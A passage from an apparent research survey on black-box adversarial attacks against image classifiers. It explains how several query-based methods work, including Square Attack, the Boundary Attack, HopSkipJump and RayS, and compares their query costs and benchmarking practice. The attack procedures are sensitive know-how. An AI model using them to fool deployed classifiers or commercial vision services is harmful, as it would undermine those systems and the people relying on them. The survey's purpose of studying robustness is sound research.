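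To use both facts, they treated the attack as a bandit problem, in which a player chooses an action in every round and learns only the result of that action. The attacker keeps a guess of the gradient from one round to the next and uses two queries per round to improve it. In each round, the attacker makes two variants of the guess by adding and subtracting a random direction, moves the image slightly along each variant and queries the model on both resulting images. The attacker then shifts the guess towards the better variant and moves the image one step along the new guess.

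Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry compared the methods on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 and a budget of 10,000 queries. These are their results for attacks with a limit on the change to any single pixel value:

| Attack | Failure rate | Average queries, all successes | Average queries, images on which NES succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
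| Bandits, carrying the guess over | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandits, carrying the guess over and using tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

On the images where NES succeeded, the bandit attack, which carries the guess over, needed 30% fewer queries. Averaged over all its successes, it used slightly more queries than NES because it also succeeded on many difficult images where NES ran out of queries. An average over successes can therefore be misleading without the failure rate.

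The bandit attack's advantage over NES did not carry over to every task. Suya and colleagues ran targeted attacks on DenseNet, another ImageNet classifier, using the class the network considered least likely as the target. NES succeeded on all 100 images with an average of 18,797 queries, while the bandit attack succeeded on 88% with an average of 51,745.

They also tried using other models as prior knowledge. They crafted an adversarial example on a group of local models and, if it did not transfer, used it as the starting point for an interactive attack. Only 3.4% of the ImageNet examples transferred directly, but the better starting points helped reduce the NES average from 18,797 queries to 14,430. On CIFAR-10, where 63.6% transferred, the average fell from 1,091 to 340. The attacker needs suitable models for the same task.

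### Random search and Square Attack

Other researchers stopped estimating gradients. In SimBA, described in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), the attacker picks a direction at random from a fixed set of perpendicular directions and moves the image a small step along it. If the probability of the true class falls, the attacker keeps the change; otherwise, the attacker tries the opposite step. The directions can be single pixels or smooth wave patterns. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) reports that SimBA with wave patterns took an average of 909 queries for untargeted attacks and 7,114 for targeted ones. Directions chosen to produce more varied outputs cut these averages by a factor of two to three.

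*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) needed still fewer queries with a method almost as simple. The attacker first covers the photograph with vertical stripes one pixel wide, randomly raising or lowering each colour in each stripe by the full ε. In every later step, the attacker picks a square at a random position, sets each colour inside it to ε above or ε below the original, and sends the picture to the model. The attacker keeps the square if the margin has shrunk and discards it otherwise. Each step takes one query. The first squares cover 5% of the image, about 67 by 67 pixels for Inception-v3, and they get smaller on a fixed schedule.

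Three features explain much of the attack's efficiency. Earlier work had found that successful attacks usually change nearly every pixel by the full ε, so this one never tries smaller changes. It changes square blocks of pixels because image networks of this type process small square patches, and a square block covers more complete patches than the same number of pixels in any other shape. It also uses stripes, to which these networks are very sensitive. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed randomly scattered pixels with independent signs instead of uniform squares, the average number of queries on ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, rose from 73 to 401. When they replaced the stripes with random noise, the average rose from 73 to 91.

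They compared their attack with the bandit attack and two others. The Parsimonious attack divides the image into blocks, decides whether to add or subtract ε for each block, and then refines the blocks. SignHunter estimates only the signs of the gradient, first for large groups of pixels and then for smaller ones. All the figures below are for Inception-v3 with ε = 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones.

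| Attack | Untargeted: failure rate | Average queries | Median queries | Targeted: failure rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4% | 957 | 218 | 7.5% | 25,341 | 18,053 |
| Parsimonious | 1.5% | 722 | 237 | 0.0% | 7,184 | 5,116 |
| SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 95 | 1.1% | 8,814 | 5,481 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 24 | 0.0% | 4,584 | 2,859 |

Andriushchenko and colleagues took some of the competing figures from other papers and tested the targeted version of SignHunter on only 100 images. For the untargeted bandit attack, they report an average of 957 queries, lower than the original 1,117. The difference arose because they corrected an error in the attack's published code, which had selected the test images without the preprocessing the network was trained on.

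The targeted median of 2,859 queries is about a quarter of the 11,550 that Ilyas and colleagues had needed against the same type of network with the same bound. Targeted attacks still took 23 times as many queries on average as untargeted ones. On VGG-16, a third ImageNet classifier, the untargeted median was one query, so in at least half of the successful attacks the random stripes alone were enough, and the attacker never had to use an answer to improve the picture.

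Square Attack's targeted attacks failed more often than the bandit attack's (33.5% compared with 24.5%) when the researchers limited the overall size of the change to an image instead of the change at each pixel.

The untargeted version also works without full score-based access. Until the attack succeeds, the true class ranks first, so the top two scores are enough to calculate the margin. The targeted version needs the target class's score, which top-k access usually hides at the start.

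All these low counts come from classifiers without defenses. Andriushchenko and colleagues also attacked a digit classifier that its developers had trained on adversarial examples to make it more robust. They allowed changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel value and ran the attack 50 times on each digit, with up to 20,000 queries per run. After up to a million queries per digit, the classifier still got 88.25% of the digits right. White-box attacks had reduced its accuracy only slightly more, to 88.13%.

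## Attacks that see only the label, 2017 to 2020

Attacks that use scores do not work directly on a service that returns only labels, because a small change to a photograph rarely changes its label. In 2017, no effective label-only attack existed for photographs.

### Four types of attack

Brendel and colleagues considered label-only attacks the most realistic, because they believed that most real systems reveal neither gradients nor scores. They also considered these attacks the least studied. They classified attacks by what the attacker uses and pointed out that simple defences existed against the three types that researchers had worked on most.

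| Type of attack | What the attacker uses | Simple defence |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | The model's gradient | Hide or flatten the gradient |
| Score-based | Confidence scores | Add randomness to the model, or flatten its scores around each input |
| Transfer-based | A surrogate trained on similar data | Train the model on adversarial examples crafted against several other models |
| Decision-based | The final decision | None described |

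They expected decision-based attacks to get past many defences that stop the other types, since even a well-defended model has to give an answer.

### The Boundary Attack

The Boundary Attack works back from an image that the model already misclassifies. In an untargeted attack, this is random noise, with each pixel value drawn evenly from 0 to 255. In a targeted attack, it is a photograph of the target class. The attacker then repeats these steps:

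1. Draw a random direction and move the image a short way along it.
2. Correct the result so that it is exactly as far from the original as before. The image has now moved sideways, on a sphere around the original.
3. Query the model. If the label is now the correct one, discard the move and start again.
4. Otherwise, move the image slightly towards the original and query the model again. Keep the new image only if the model still misclassifies it.

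The attacker adjusts the length of both moves during the attack. If the decision boundary is nearly flat at this scale, about half of the sideways moves should stay on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the boundary curves too much for moves of this length, and the attacker shortens them. The inward moves must also shrink as the image approaches the original, and the attack ends when their length is close to zero.

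Brendel and colleagues tested the attack on 250 ImageNet photographs and found that it changed them about as little as white-box attacks did. On ResNet-50, its typical change was smaller than that of one strong white-box attack and slightly larger than that of another. But it took an average of 1.2 million queries per image, measured on 20 images. The first white-box attack ran the network 16,000 times and computed 16,000 gradients, and the second needed only 7 runs and 37 gradients.

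The attack used much of the 1.2 million queries to shrink changes that were already invisible. In one targeted attack, the researchers started with a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved it towards one of a cat. After about 10,000 queries, people could clearly recognise the cat and see no trace of the dog, but the network still answered "Dalmatian". The query count therefore depends heavily on when the attacker stops.

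The Boundary Attack also worked against defensive distillation, which trains a network to output probabilities very close to 0 and 1 so that the gradient vanishes. Distillation had cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. On handwritten digits, the Boundary Attack needed only slightly larger changes to fool a distilled network than an ordinary one.

Brendel and colleagues then attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one that recognised more than 500 brands and another that recognised more than 10,000 celebrities. They chose several photographs that the models identified correctly, cropped them to 100 by 100 pixels, and looked for changes that would make the model return a different name or none. They published five examples for each model but no success rate or query counts. Most of the changes were much larger than on ImageNet networks, and some left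 slightly visible noise.

The Clarifai test is good evidence that the attack can work on a model of unknown design, but it shows little about how often the attack works or how many queries it needs. It also does not support the claim that real systems hide their scores, because Clarifai returned a confidence score with each label and the researchers withheld it from the attack.

### Measuring the distance to the boundary

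In the Boundary Attack, the attacker learns almost nothing from a discarded move except that it failed. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) introduced Opt, an attack that searches for a direction instead of an image. For each direction θ from the original photograph, g(θ) is the distance at which the label changes, which the attacker can measure using only labels. Unlike the label, this distance usually changes smoothly as the direction turns, so the attacker can minimise it with the same methods that work on scores.

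Suppose an image had only two values, x₁ and x₂, so that it was a point in a plane. The original is at (0, 0), and the classifier gives the wrong label wherever x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1. The decision boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. The attacker starts with a misclassified image at (2, 0).

A binary search between (0, 0) and (2, 0) finds the boundary at (1, 0), so the distance in this direction is 1. If the attacker turns slightly upwards, to the direction (1, 0.1), a second binary search gives a shorter distance of 0.91. The attacker can keep turning until the distance stops shrinking, which happens at the nearest boundary point, (0.5, 0.5), at a distance of 0.71.

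A photograph has far too many directions to try one by one, so Cheng, Le and colleagues used random ones:

ĝ = [(g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β] u

Here u is a random direction and β is a small number, 0.005 in their tests. This is the random-direction estimate from the attacks that use scores, with a distance in place of the score. They averaged the estimate over 20 random directions at each step.

The ℓ2 distance between an altered image and its original is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the Opt attack reached an average distance of 4.7 after about 127,000 queries, and the Boundary Attack reached 6.0 after about 123,000. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, however, Opt produced slightly larger changes than the Boundary Attack after about 140,000 queries. Opt also worked on boosted decision trees, which have no gradient even for a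 white-box attacker, and found small changes within about 30,000 queries.

### One query instead of a binary search

Opt needs many queries because each value of g takes a binary search, which can use tens of queries. In *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019), the attacker uses one query to find out whether the distance has shrunk, by checking the label at the old distance in the new direction.

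In the plane, the old direction was (1, 0) and the old distance was 1. The point at distance 1 in the direction (1, 0.1) is roughly (0.995, 0.100). Its coordinates add up to more than 1, so the label is wrong. The point is therefore already past the boundary, and the distance to the boundary is shorter in the new direction. The attacker learns from this query that the new distance is less than 1, but not that it is 0.91.

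Sign-OPT tries 200 random directions in each step. It adds up the directions that shortened the distance, subtracts those that did not, and turns towards the result. This takes 200 queries, plus a few searches to choose the step length and measure the new distance. Opt runs a binary search for each direction, so if a search takes 20 queries, Opt uses 400 queries to try only 20 directions.

Cheng, Singh and colleagues compared the attacks on ResNet-50, counting an attack as successful if it brought the ℓ2 distance below 3. After 30,000 queries, Sign-OPT had succeeded on 50% of the images, the Boundary Attack on 16.6% and Opt on 14%. Discarding the size of each difference therefore hurt the attack much less than using extra queries to measure it. After 160,000 queries, Sign-OPT had succeeded on 90%, compared with 80% for the white-box attack they used as a reference.

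### Averaging labels at the boundary

HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, also gets one piece of directional information from each query, but it looks for the gradient of the classifier at a point on the boundary. The attacker first uses binary search to find such a point, x, and then queries B random points close to it:

v = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b

Each u_b is a random direction of length 1, and δ is the small distance from x to the probes. The value of φ is +1 if the label is wrong (or, in a targeted attack, is the target class) and −1 otherwise. The vector v points approximately in the direction that moves the image away from the correct label fastest.

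In the plane, x is (1, 0). Let δ be 0.1, and let the four probes go right, up, left and down:

| Direction u | Point queried | Sum of coordinates | φ | φ × u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1.1, 0) | 1.1 | +1 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0.1) | 1.1 | +1 | (0, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | (0.9, 0) | 0.9 | −1 | (1, 0) |
| (0, −1) | (1, −0.1) | 0.9 | −1 | (0, 1) |

The average of the last column is (0.5, 0.5), which points along (1, 1), at a right angle to the boundary. Probes that land on the wrong side of the boundary are as useful as the others, because the minus sign reverses their direction. When the directions are random, their components along the boundary cancel on average. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright proved that the direction of the expected estimate approaches that of the true gradient as δ approaches zero.

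The attacker moves from (1, 0) along this direction. In the first round, the step is as long as the current distance to the original, which is 1, so the attacker arrives at (1.71, 0.71). A binary search from there back towards the original finds the boundary at (0.71, 0.29), which is 0.77 from the original. Later steps are shorter, and after the second round the distance is 0.73, compared with a minimum possible distance of 0.71.

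The estimate works only close to the boundary. Further away, all the probes return the same label, and the average is only noise. Even after a binary search, x is never exactly on the boundary, so one label may be more common than the other. To correct for this, the attacker subtracts the average φ from each φ value. If 90 of 100 probes return the wrong label, the average is 0.8, so each of those 90 counts for 0.2 and each of the other ten counts for −1.8.

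HopSkipJump uses 100 probes in its first round and gradually more in later rounds. It needs far fewer queries per estimate than the 2,500 that Ilyas and colleagues used, because it uses each label directly instead of first building proxy scores.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright compared three attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs, with ResNet-50 as the target. These are the median ℓ2 distances from the original after a given number of queries:

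| Attack | Aim | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Untargeted | 36.9 | 32.0 | 2.7 |
| Opt | Untargeted | 33.6 | 13.9 | 5.3 |
| HopSkipJump | Untargeted | 9.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Boundary Attack | Targeted | 87.5 | 82.9 | 40.9 |
| Opt | Targeted | 84.4 | 71.8 | 53.8 |
| HopSkipJump | Targeted | 72.0 | 38.8 | 11.0 |

HopSkipJump did best in every column. But its targeted attacks produced images further from the original after 20,000 queries than its untargeted attacks did after 1,000. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suggest this is partly because a targeted attack starts from an arbitrary picture of the target class, and may get stuck if that picture is a poor choice.

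### A fixed set of directions

These attacks were designed mainly for ℓ2 distance. Many other papers limit the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. If the original is at (0, 0), the point (1, 0) is at an ℓ∞ distance of 1 and (0.5, 0.5) is at 0.5.

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) is an attack for this measure that estimates no gradient. The attacker considers only directions that raise or lower each value by the same amount, for the same reason as in Square Attack. An image with n values has 2ⁿ such directions, far too many to try them all, but the attacker can search them step by step.

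The attacker starts with the direction that raises every pixel value and measures the distance to the boundary. The attacker then reverses the sign in one block of the image and queries the point at the current best distance along this new direction. If the label there is correct, the new direction cannot be better (assuming it crosses the boundary only once), and the attacker drops it after a single query. If the label is wrong, the new direction is better, and a binary search finds the new distance. After trying all the blocks, the attacker cuts them in half and continues.

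In the plane, the starting direction (1, 1) happens to be the best one. Reversing the second sign gives (1, −1), and the attacker queries (0.5, −0.5). Its coordinates add up to 0, so the label is correct and the attacker drops the direction. Sign-OPT makes the same check with its single queries but uses the results to estimate a gradient, whereas RayS uses them to avoid unnecessary searches.

Chen and Gu attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs on ResNet-50, with ε = 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries:

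| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt | 14.2% | 1,345 | 656 |
| Sign-OPT | 36.0% | 3,104 | 2,434 |
| HopSkipJump | 19.9% | 750 | 183 |
| RayS | 99.8% | 574 | 296 |

The averages and medians include only successful attacks. Chen and Gu warn that this makes Opt and HopSkipJump look better than they are, because those attacks succeeded on few photographs, presumably the easiest ones. They also note that Sign-OPT was designed for ℓ2 distance.

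RayS did surprisingly well against models trained to resist attacks. Chen and Gu tested five of these on CIFAR-10 with up to 40,000 queries per image. One model still classified about 75% of the images correctly under a standard white-box attack and 69% under Square Attack, which reads scores, but only 47% under RayS. RayS also beat the white-box and score-based attacks on two other models, but was slightly weaker on the remaining two.

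Chen and Gu's explanation is that the other attacks optimize a number calculated from the scores, which can be a poor guide to how close an image is to being misclassified. The distance to the boundary measures this directly. An attacker who has scores can ignore them and run RayS, so extra information never makes the best available attack worse. But it can lead researchers to choose a worse attack and so overestimate a model's robustness.

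### Total queries in one test

These papers used different images, stopping rules and measures, so their query counts are hard to compare. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, ran all five attacks on ResNet-50 in a study of which queries a content filter would flag. They recorded the median number of queries each attack took to bring the median distance down to a fixed value:

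| Distance to reach | Attack | Total queries |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 distance of 10 | Opt | 9,731 |
| ℓ2 distance of 10 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 |
| ℓ2 distance of 10 | Sign-OPT | 2,873 |
| ℓ2 distance of 10 | HopSkipJump | 1,752 |
| ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 | HopSkipJump | 3,591 |
| ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 | RayS | 328 |

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an ℓ2 distance of 10 corresponds to a typical change of between six and seven brightness steps out of 255 in each colour value. An ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 means that no colour value changes by more than eight steps. The two targets are similar in size but are different conditions, so RayS's 328 queries should not be ranked with the four ℓ2 results.

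For ℓ2 distance, the best of these attacks needed less than a fifth as many queries as the worst. For ℓ∞ distance, RayS needed about an eleventh as many as HopSkipJump. The order within the ℓ2 group is less certain, because the Boundary Attack beat Opt here but Cheng, Le and colleagues had found the reverse. In the test by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, the Boundary Attack's median distance was 32 after 5,000 queries, but Debenedetti and colleagues reduced it to 10 with fewer queries. Settings and starting images can greatly affect an attack that works by small random moves. Cheng, Singh and colleagues found Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump about equally efficient on digits and CIFAR-10.

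HopSkipJump's success rate of 19.9% in Chen and Gu's table also looks too low. When its designers tested it on ResNet-50, the median ℓ∞ distance was 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so at least half of the attacks were well within Chen and Gu's bound of 0.05. Debenedetti and colleagues reached a median distance of 8/255, or about 0.031, in 3,591 queries. RayS was clearly more efficient in both comparisons, but probably not by as much as the gap between 99.8% and 19.9% suggests.

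Debenedetti and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, so their query counts are not comparable with the median of 2.7 million that Ilyas and colleagues reported for targeted label-only attacks. Targeted attacks remained much harder. After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's targeted attacks on ImageNet had a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.091, nearly twice the 0.05 bound used by Ilyas and colleagues.

A fairer comparison is between RayS and Square Attack, since both were tested in untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with ε = 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Square Attack took 197 queries on average, with a median of 24. RayS took 748, with a median of 370. Both succeeded on about 99% of the images or more. On this evidence, an untargeted attack without access to scores needed about four times as many queries on average, and about 15 times as many at the median. These ratios are approximate because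 the two attacks were tested on different images.

Researchers have continued to reduce the number of queries since 2020. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) used a surrogate model to guide a label-only attack and reported about five times the success rate of earlier methods at small budgets such as 100 and 250 queries. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) describes a faster way to search for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest, the problem that Opt introduced.

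### Why yes-or-no answers can be enough

In *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012) analysed mathematically how quickly someone can minimise a function by learning only which of two inputs gives the lower value. This was several years before anyone used such a search to attack image classifiers. Opticians use a similar method when they ask only whether one lens is better or worse than another, and a series of such answers leads to a good prescription.

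An attacker who sees only the label can tell which of two directions has the shorter distance to the boundary by querying the point in the new direction at the old direction's boundary distance.

The method that Jamieson and colleagues analysed changes one variable at a time. It picks a variable at random, finds its best value with a kind of binary search that takes a few comparisons per halving, and then moves on to another. If some answers are wrong, it repeats a comparison until the majority is clear.

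Jamieson and colleagues compared this with a searcher who sees the function's values with random noise added. After T queries on a function of n variables, no method that uses such values can guarantee an expected error smaller than some constant times √(n/T). With comparisons of the same noisy values, their method achieves an error of about n × √(n/T), leaving aside constants and logarithms. Both bounds halve when the number of queries quadruples, so a searcher who sees only comparisons may have an error up to n times larger but makes progress at the same rate. They left open whether a better method could remove that factor of n.

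Comparisons work much better without noise. If each answer is correct with a fixed probability above one half, no matter how close the two values are, the error falls exponentially with the square root of T/n. This is roughly the attacker's situation when the classifier always gives the same image the same label.

These results apply to bowl-shaped functions, which have a single lowest point and curve upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere. The distance to a neural network's decision boundary need not have this shape. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on the same image, the runs ended at two clearly different changes to the image, similar in size. The convergence proofs for Opt and Sign-OPT therefore show only that the attacker will approach a direction from which small turns no longer help, which may not be the best direction overall.

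The theory also predicts actual query counts poorly. Even without noise, the number of comparisons needed for a given precision grows in proportion to n, which is about 150,000 for a typical ImageNet picture, yet RayS succeeded in a median of 328 queries. An attacker needs only a boundary point within the perturbation bound, not the nearest one, and RayS can often find such a point by changing large blocks of pixels together, long before it has tested each pixel separately.

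## How the query count became the standard measure, and what it leaves out

By 2020, papers usually ranked black-box attacks by the share of images on which they succeeded and the mean and median number of queries they took. All three measures depend on the query budget, and the budgets researchers allowed had shrunk a great deal in a few years.

### From a million queries to a few hundred

The earliest attacks on photographs had loose query limits. ZOO could use 384,000 queries in an untargeted attack on ImageNet, and the Boundary Attack ran until it stopped making progress. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues allowed a million queries per image, enough for nearly every attack with full scores to finish. Later that year, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry lowered the cap to 10,000 and reported the failure rate alongside the average query count. Square Attack and RayS kept that cap for untargeted attacks.

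Attacks had become more efficient, but the task had also become easier. The million-query cap applied to targeted attacks and the 10,000-query cap to untargeted ones. The targeted attack with a median of 11,550 queries would have failed on more than half of its images under the 10,000-query cap. Andriushchenko and colleagues still allowed 100,000 queries for targeted attacks.

Shukla, Sahu and colleagues observed in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2021) that recent papers typically allowed about 10,000 or 100,000 queries per image. They asked whether a label-only attack could succeed with fewer than 1,000.

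The attack by Shukla and colleagues uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for problems in which each measurement takes a lot of time or money. The attacker fits a statistical model to the target's answers and uses it to predict the result of each untried change, along with the uncertainty of that prediction. For each query, the attacker sends the change with the largest expected improvement. An answer counts as 0 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct, so until the first success every answer is −1 and the attacker learns only which changes to avoid. The method fails with as many variables as a photograph has, so the researchers searched a much smaller set of patterns, described by 972 numbers in one example, and expanded each pattern to full size before sending it.

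They reported two to ten times the success rate of earlier attacks, with a tenth to a twentieth of the queries. By 2024, Park, Miller and McLaughlin were testing budgets of 100 and 250 queries.

Lowering the query cap can make an attack look more efficient without improving it. Suppose an attack needs 100 queries for half of the images and 9,000 for the other half. Under a cap of 10,000, its successes take 4,550 queries on average. Under a cap of 1,000, the attack fails on the harder half, and the average for its successes falls to 100.

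### Why researchers count queries

Queries are easy to count, since the attack program only has to add one each time it calls the model. With the same images, model and random numbers, an attack should also use the same number of queries on any hardware. Researchers can therefore compare a new attack with published figures without rerunning every older one. Andriushchenko and colleagues did this for some of Square Attack's competitors. The count is also a rough guide to the attacker's fees and risk of detection, although queries do not all cost the same.

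Averages over a large set of images are fairly stable too. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested this with *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark that runs many attacks in one program. They drew five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class. Success rates and average query counts changed little from set to set, and the attacks ranked in the same order.

Individual photographs varied much more. Some took many queries and no attack worked on others, and both kinds tended to lie far from the decision boundary. An average over 1,000 photographs is therefore useful for comparing attacks, but it doesn't reliably predict how many queries one photograph will need.

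The count also depends on the model being attacked. To compare classifiers, Zheng and colleagues divided the average number of queries by the success rate, so a higher figure means a harder target. For most attacks, the newer ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 scored higher than the older ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Many of the low counts published in 2019 and 2020 come from attacks on ResNet-50 and networks of a similar age, and probably understate the effort needed against newer ones.

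### Averages and failed attacks

An attack that fails on difficult images can appear more efficient than one that succeeds on them, as the comparison of NES with the bandit attack showed. In a hypothetical case, researchers test two attacks on 100 images with a cap of 10,000 queries per image. Attack A succeeds on 50 images, using 200 queries for each, and fails on the rest. Attack B succeeds on all 100, using 1,000 queries for each.

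| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 100% |
| Average queries, successes only | 200 | 1,000 |
| Average queries, all images | 5,100 | 1,000 |
| Total queries divided by successes | 10,200 | 1,000 |

When only successes are counted, A averages a fifth as many queries as B. But A also used 10,000 queries on each of the 50 images where it failed, so its average over all images is (50 × 200 + 50 × 10,000) / 100 = 5,100, about five times B's.

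Which average matters depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who needs one particular image to succeed should choose B, because A has only an even chance of working however long it runs. An attacker who has many images and does not mind which of them succeed does better with A. After a few trials, this attacker notices that A either works within 200 queries or not at all, and gives up on each image after 200. A hundred images then take 20,000 queries and yield 50 successes, or 400 queries per success, compared with 1,000 for B.

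Averaging over all images also has a weakness, because the result depends on the query cap. With a cap of 1,000 queries, A's average would have been 600 and B's still 1,000, while with a cap of 1,800 the two would have been equal. The median can be even more sensitive to a small change in the number of successes. If A had succeeded on 51 images, its median over all images would have been 200, but with 49 successes it would have been 10,000.

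Zheng and colleagues compared classifiers by dividing the average query count by the success rate, but the result still depends on which images the average includes. For A, it is 400 if the average covers only successes and 10,200 if it covers all images.

A graph of the success rate against the number of queries avoids these problems. Attack A's line rises to 50% at 200 queries and stays there, while B's stays at zero until 1,000 and then jumps to 100%. A reader can see which attack succeeds more often at any budget up to the cap. If a paper reports only averages, it should at least give the success rate and the cap, and explain how it counted failures.

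### One attack out of 164

Averages can mislead even when two attackers have the same access and resources, and published comparisons often involve attackers whose access and resources differ. Suya and colleagues collected 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers from 2014 to 2023, 102 of them from major security and machine-learning conferences. They grouped the attacks by the attacker's access and resources, whereas earlier surveys had grouped them by method. Their criteria were whether the attacker can query the model interactively, how much each answer reveals, how much data the attacker holds, and how closely that data resembles the target's training data.

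Only one of the 164 attacks was designed for top-k access. Ilyas and colleagues used this partial-information attack on Google Cloud Vision. Yet Suya and colleagues consider top-k access the most likely situation for someone attacking a commercial service. Clarifai's models, for example, return scores for at most 200 classes. Google's service has tens of thousands of possible labels, and an ordinary customer would have little use for a score for every one.

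To test whether researchers could easily fill this gap, Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to targeted attacks in which the attacker sees only the top class and its score. Their version approaches the original photograph in the same way as the attack by Ilyas and colleagues, but that attack's fixed threshold for moving closer did not work here, so they replaced it with one that halves after ten unsuccessful attempts in a row.

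With a budget of 100,000 queries, the new attack clearly beat the one by Ilyas and colleagues as the number of queries grew. But SignFlip, an existing attack that uses only the label, not the score, mostly did better than both.

The result shows that researchers have put far more work into label-only attacks, not that the top score is useless. The best published attack against services that return only the top score therefore can't be used to judge how much that restriction protects them.

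At 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded about 20% of the time, while attacks with full scores succeeded nearly always. The adapted Square Attack succeeded more than 30% of the time in its test, and Suya and colleagues expect that using the top score better could raise this rate considerably.

These figures come from their discussion of targeted attacks. In untargeted attacks, RayS nearly always succeeded within the same budget without any scores, so how well hiding scores protects a model depends largely on whether the attacker needs a particular wrong class.

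Another gap is that none of the surveyed attacks assumed the attacker had plenty of data that resembled the target's training data only partly or not at all. Suya and colleagues think this may be the most realistic case, since anyone can collect many images from the internet but few outsiders can obtain a company's private training set. Someone attacking a medical image classifier, for instance, might have all of ImageNet but no medical scans.

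### Surrogates and the cost of preparation

An attacker with a good surrogate model can do much of the work before sending the first query, so comparing attacks by query count can be unfair. Suya and colleagues showed this with ODS-RGF, an attack from *Diversity can be Transferred* that uses surrogates to choose the directions in which it tests the target. The original paper had found that ODS-RGF needed fewer queries than Square Attack, which uses no surrogates.

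Suya and colleagues combined Square Attack with the same four surrogates. Their attack, Hybrid-Square, tries a transfer attack first, as the earlier *Hybrid Batch Attacks* did, and runs Square Attack only if that fails.

| Attack | Use of surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | To choose directions | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | To craft the first attempt | 100% | 117 |

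Square Attack with surrogates needed about a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF and a twentieth as many as Square Attack alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from the surrogates, and the newer method, ODS-RGF, used them less effectively than a simple combination of two older methods.

Query counts also vary much more between images than the average of 117 suggests. An attack takes one query if the example transfers and may take thousands if it doesn't. If each image whose example didn't transfer had needed 2,317 queries, the average in the first row, an overall average of 117 would mean that about 95% had transferred immediately. The actual share could differ, because the images that didn't transfer may be unusually difficult.

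None of the three averages includes the work of obtaining the surrogates. For ImageNet this may be close to nothing, because anyone can download trained models. For a private malware detector or a bank's fraud model, the attacker may have to collect data and train a surrogate, or use queries to copy the target. Suya and colleagues mention one copying method that needs no training data but uses at least four million queries on CIFAR-10 models. That adds at least 4,000 queries per image if the attacker uses the copy on 1,000 images, or at least four per image if they use it on a million. Most papers define the budget per image, which leaves out this initial work.

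### The case for reporting running time

The query count also leaves out computation on the attacker's own machine. Suya and colleagues argue that papers should also report local running time, which is how long the attack takes on that machine.

Suya and colleagues compared RayS with the Bayesian attack by Shukla and colleagues on Inception-v3. Both attacks were untargeted and label-only. The Bayesian attack had a limit of 1,000 queries, and RayS had a limit of 10,000. The Bayesian attack succeeded more often at low query counts, but RayS was far ahead on a plot of success against running time.

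The Bayesian attack is slow because choosing each query takes a lot of calculation. Its statistical model compares every query with every other, in a table with one row and one column per query. After 1,000 queries the table has a million entries, and after 10,000 it would have 100 million. RayS only has to reverse the signs in one block of the image and check the label.

An attacker who fears detection might therefore prefer the Bayesian attack, while one who holds an encrypted copy of the model and can query it without limit would prefer RayS. But when the attacker could see all the scores, Square Attack beat a Bayesian attack on both measures. In Suya and colleagues' targeted label-only tests, the Bayesian attack never succeeded within its query limit.

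Comparisons of transfer attacks have a similar problem. With no queries to the target to count, researchers usually compare these attacks after a fixed number of steps on the surrogate, but a step can take much longer in one attack than in another. Zheng and colleagues call this number a "query number budget" too, although the queries go to the attacker's own model.

Suya and colleagues ran 11 transfer attacks for 30 minutes on each batch of five images. In a targeted test, one of them, MIDI-FGSM, succeeded less than 20% of the time after the usual 40 steps, but nearly 80% of the time when it ran for longer. Even then it took less time than 40 steps of the slower Admix-FGSM. With equal time, it also beat SMI-FGSM, which had done slightly better when both took 100 steps, because MIDI-FGSM was nearly twice as fast.

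Unlike query counts, running time depends on the machine and the quality of the code. Suya and colleagues ran one experiment at a time on the same computer to keep their times comparable, but another laboratory would have to rerun all the attacks to add a new one to the ranking. They acknowledge this difficulty and recommend using running time alongside the query count for interactive attacks.

A broader argument is that real attackers care about total effort, including the time people spend preparing the attack. This argument draws on research that found attackers prefer cheap methods they can easily automate. Neither the number of queries nor computing time fully measures this effort.

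### How NIST defines query access

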